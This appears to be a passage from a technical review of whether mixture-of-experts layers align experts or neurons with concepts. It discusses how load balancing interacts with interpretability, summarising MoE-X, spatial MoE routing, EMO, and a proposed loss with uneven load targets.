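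Average polysemanticity fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, in models based on two image networks. The average includes only experts whose removal changed accuracy. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because with 32 experts and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average expert has to cover at least 31 classes. With 1,024 experts, there is roughly one per class. The experiment therefore confirms that a shortage of experts causes mixing, but it can't show how unequal class frequencies affect experts, since ImageNet's classes are about equally common.

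An ablation on the same task is close to a test of how balance affects interpretability. Models with batch normalization had more monosemantic experts than models without it, particularly when there were many experts. If normalization made expert use more even here, as it did in PEER, then more even use went with more monosemantic experts. However, the classes were of equal size, which is the easiest case for balancing.

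A second task was predicting hair color in portraits of celebrities, where models often do badly on blond men because they are rare in the data. A linear final layer classified 34.6% of them correctly, and a multilinear layer with 128 experts classified 40.9%. Oldfield and colleagues then averaged the experts' coefficients over the training images of blond men and used this average to correct the output. Accuracy on the group rose to 84.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. The correction used a weighted combination of experts, so it didn't need a single expert for the rare group.

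### Readable neurons inside balanced experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, look for meaning in neurons instead of experts. Their design, MoE-X, has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 for each token. It keeps an ordinary balancing loss with a weight of 0.001. When the load is equal, each expert receives a quarter of all tokens, so no expert could correspond to a narrow concept.

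They treat the layer as one very wide network. If $z_i$ holds the neuron activations inside expert $i$, one can join all of them into a single vector, multiplied by the router's weights:

$$z = (g_1 z_1, \; g_2 z_2, \; \dots, \; g_8 z_8), \qquad y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

The entries for the six unselected experts are zero. The balancing loss affects how often each block of this vector is active, but it doesn't set a target for individual neurons. A neuron can respond to a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, while its expert receives a quarter of all tokens. Equal expert load therefore conflicts much less with uneven concept frequencies when the units of interpretation are neurons.

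MoE-X makes two changes to keep most neurons inactive. Its experts use the ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero, and its router selects the experts that it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. For an expert with $D$ neurons, the predicted number of active neurons is $D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs, estimated from the expert's weights and the token's vector.

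This router has no separate weights, so a balancing loss on its scores changes the experts. To lower a busy expert's score, training must make more of its neurons active, which works against the design's aim. The effect may be small at a loss weight of 0.001. The chess experiments that follow all use this loss weight, so they can't measure the effect.

Yang and colleagues trained small models, all with the same number of active parameters, on the written moves of 16 million chess games. Chess is useful here because the true board position is always known. The coverage score is the average, over all properties of the position, of the F1 score of the single neuron that best detects each property. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

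| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Monet, first version | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet, second version | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |

An ordinary Switch layer already did much better than the dense model, so splitting a layer into a few experts can make neurons more interpretable even if the experts are very broad. Most of the further gain came from ReLU, which on its own raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The new router alone raised reconstruction only to 0.740 and lowered coverage to 0.404. Using both changes together gave the best result.

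PEER and both versions of Monet did worse than the dense model. Each neuron in PEER is a whole expert, so its poor result also applies to experts as units. Making experts very small is evidently not enough to make them match nameable concepts. Yang and colleagues suspect that building keys or experts out of shared parts ties the experts' routing scores together, which keeps them from acting independently. This is plausible given what pairing does in the two-by-two example, but they didn't test it separately. The interpretability scores also count only a list of board properties, so a neuron with a clear meaning that isn't on the list gets no credit.

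Yang and colleagues tested language models by having another model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then predict from each description which texts would activate the neuron. The smaller MoE-X did about as well on this test as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. Lasy and colleagues' objection still applies, because an expert whose neurons are individually interpretable can receive unrelated inputs.

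### Routing by error instead of load

In *Spatial Mixture-of-Experts*, Dryden and Hoefler (2022) give the most direct argument for dropping balance. They designed a layer for data on a fixed grid, such as weather maps, where the right computation depends on the location. They point out that balancing losses may not suit this layer because some experts may need to specialize in rare types of location.

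Their router is a table with one learned score for each expert at each location, and it ignores the input. A separate loss trains this table by treating routing as a classification task:

1. The training program looks at the error signal for each selected expert at each location, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there.
2. If the signal is among the largest 30%, the program counts the selection as wrong. Otherwise it counts as right.
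3. An expert that was right gets a target of 1. An expert that was wrong gets a target of 0, and the experts that were not selected share a target of 1 equally among themselves.

With three experts and one selected, the selected expert's target is 1 if the choice was right, and the other two get 0. If the choice was wrong, the selected expert's target is 0 and the others get ½ each. The experts that did not run therefore also get a signal, which they do not in ordinary top-k training. They gain a location because the current expert does badly there, not because they are idle. The program also reduces an expert's update at locations where selecting it was wrong. Dryden and Hoefler call this damping.

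They tested the layer on simulated heat spreading over a 64 × 64 grid with three types of region, each with its own diffusion rate. A single layer with three experts had to predict the next state. The importance loss in this table is the one Shazeer and colleagues used, and the routing noise consists of random changes to the scores.

| Training method | Points predicted to within 1% |
|---|---|
| Routing loss and damping | 100.0% |
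| Routing loss, damping and importance loss | 100.0% |
| Routing loss, damping and routing noise | 95.7% |
| None of these | 91.5% |
| Importance loss only | 90.8% |
| Routing noise only | 73.9% |

The importance loss neither helped nor hurt when the routing loss was present, and it could not replace the routing loss. But this is a weak test of whether balancing does harm, because the importance loss evens out the sums of the scores, and this layer doesn't use the size of a score after selecting an expert. In principle, training could satisfy the loss by shrinking a common expert's scores without assigning any location to a different expert.

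In the successful runs, the routing map matched the true regions and each expert learned the correct rule for its region. Because the true regions and rules are known, one can verify that these experts meet both conditions for concept alignment. With six experts instead of three, the layer learned duplicate rules and still routed every location correctly. Splitting can therefore happen without balancing, simply because the layer has more experts than it needs.

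Another experiment shows that leaving out balancing is not enough to keep experts aligned with concepts. Dryden and Hoefler started from a routing table that matched experts to concepts perfectly and trained the layer with the prediction loss alone. Accuracy reached 96.0%, then fell to 91.6% as training continued and the routing got worse. When they froze the table, the experts learned their rules perfectly. They think the routing got worse because predicting a continuous quantity gives the experts useful gradients but gives the router little information about whether it chose well.

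On real weather data, the layer used its experts without collapsing. Performance improved further when the researchers initially assigned half the experts to land and half to sea, even though sea covers most of the planet. A fixed random table did worse than a standard network.

The routing loss would be hard to transfer to language models. On the heat task, a perfect model makes no errors, so a large error is good evidence that the input went to the wrong expert. In text, many tokens are hard to predict whichever expert handles them. A rule that counts the largest 30% of errors as routing mistakes would keep moving those tokens between experts needlessly.

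### Keeping a document's tokens together

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) keeps an equal-load target but restricts which experts each token can use. The model has 127 routed experts per layer and one shared expert, and runs 8 experts per token. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document, picks the $d$ experts with the highest averages, and restricts all of the document's tokens to that pool. The value of $d$ varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. The documents don't need subject labels.

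In this design, a balancing loss computed over a few documents pushes each document's tokens to spread across all the experts, while the document's pool restricts them to a few. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that this conflict made training unstable. They solved it by balancing over the global batch, which lets different documents use different pools while overall use stays even.

They compared the result with a standard model trained on the same trillion tokens. For each subject in the MMLU exam, they kept only the most relevant experts and did no further training.

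| Experts kept per layer | Standard model, MMLU accuracy | EMO, MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| 64 | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| 32 | 30.8% | 41.4% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 36.1% |

With 16 experts, the standard model does no better than guessing, while EMO loses only three points. The full EMO model scores slightly lower than the standard one on several other tests, such as a set of school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). Wang, Bhagia and Min also report that groups of experts in EMO correspond to subjects such as mathematics and code, whereas those in the standard model correspond to surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation.

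In EMO, the meaningful unit is a group of experts, and even a group can't belong entirely to a rare subject. If all 127 experts receive equal load, a subject with 1% of the tokens can fill only 1.27 of them, but its documents require a pool of at least eight. On average, at least 84% of the tokens those eight experts receive must therefore come from other subjects. Global balancing allows related subjects to share a pool. That may be enough for EMO, which is meant to let people run part of a model.

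### What an uneven load target would involve

None of these designs gives experts unequal load targets, but the usual methods would need only small changes to do so. Let $q_i$ be the share of the load intended for expert $i$, with the shares adding up to one. A modified Switch loss would be

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f_i P_i}{q_i}$$

When every $q_i$ equals $1/N$, this is the ordinary loss. If each expert's load matches its average probability, the loss with targets is lowest when each load equals its target. A router bias could be adjusted toward the same targets by comparing each expert's token count with $q_i$ times the total instead of with the average.

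Suppose that the targets in the earlier example of eight concepts follow the same curve as the concept frequencies, which are proportional to one over rank. Assigning one whole concept to each expert then gives the lowest possible loss, $\alpha$, while equal use gives $1.53\,\alpha$. The loss therefore favors alignment instead of working against it as before. The busiest experts would still need extra copies on the hardware, as they do in DeepSeek-V3.

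A developer would have to choose the shape of the curve, but not which concept belongs to which expert, because training could match them up. If the targets don't fit the real frequencies, concepts must still split and merge. Running several experts per token also limits how uneven the targets can be. With 128 experts and targets proportional to one over rank, the busiest expert would have a target of 18% of the load. But a token can go to each expert only once, so when a layer runs 8 experts per token, no expert can take more than 12.5% of the load. The flatter curve that Ayonrinde fitted to autoencoder features would stay within this limit, with 4.4% for the busiest expert and 0.25% for the least busy.
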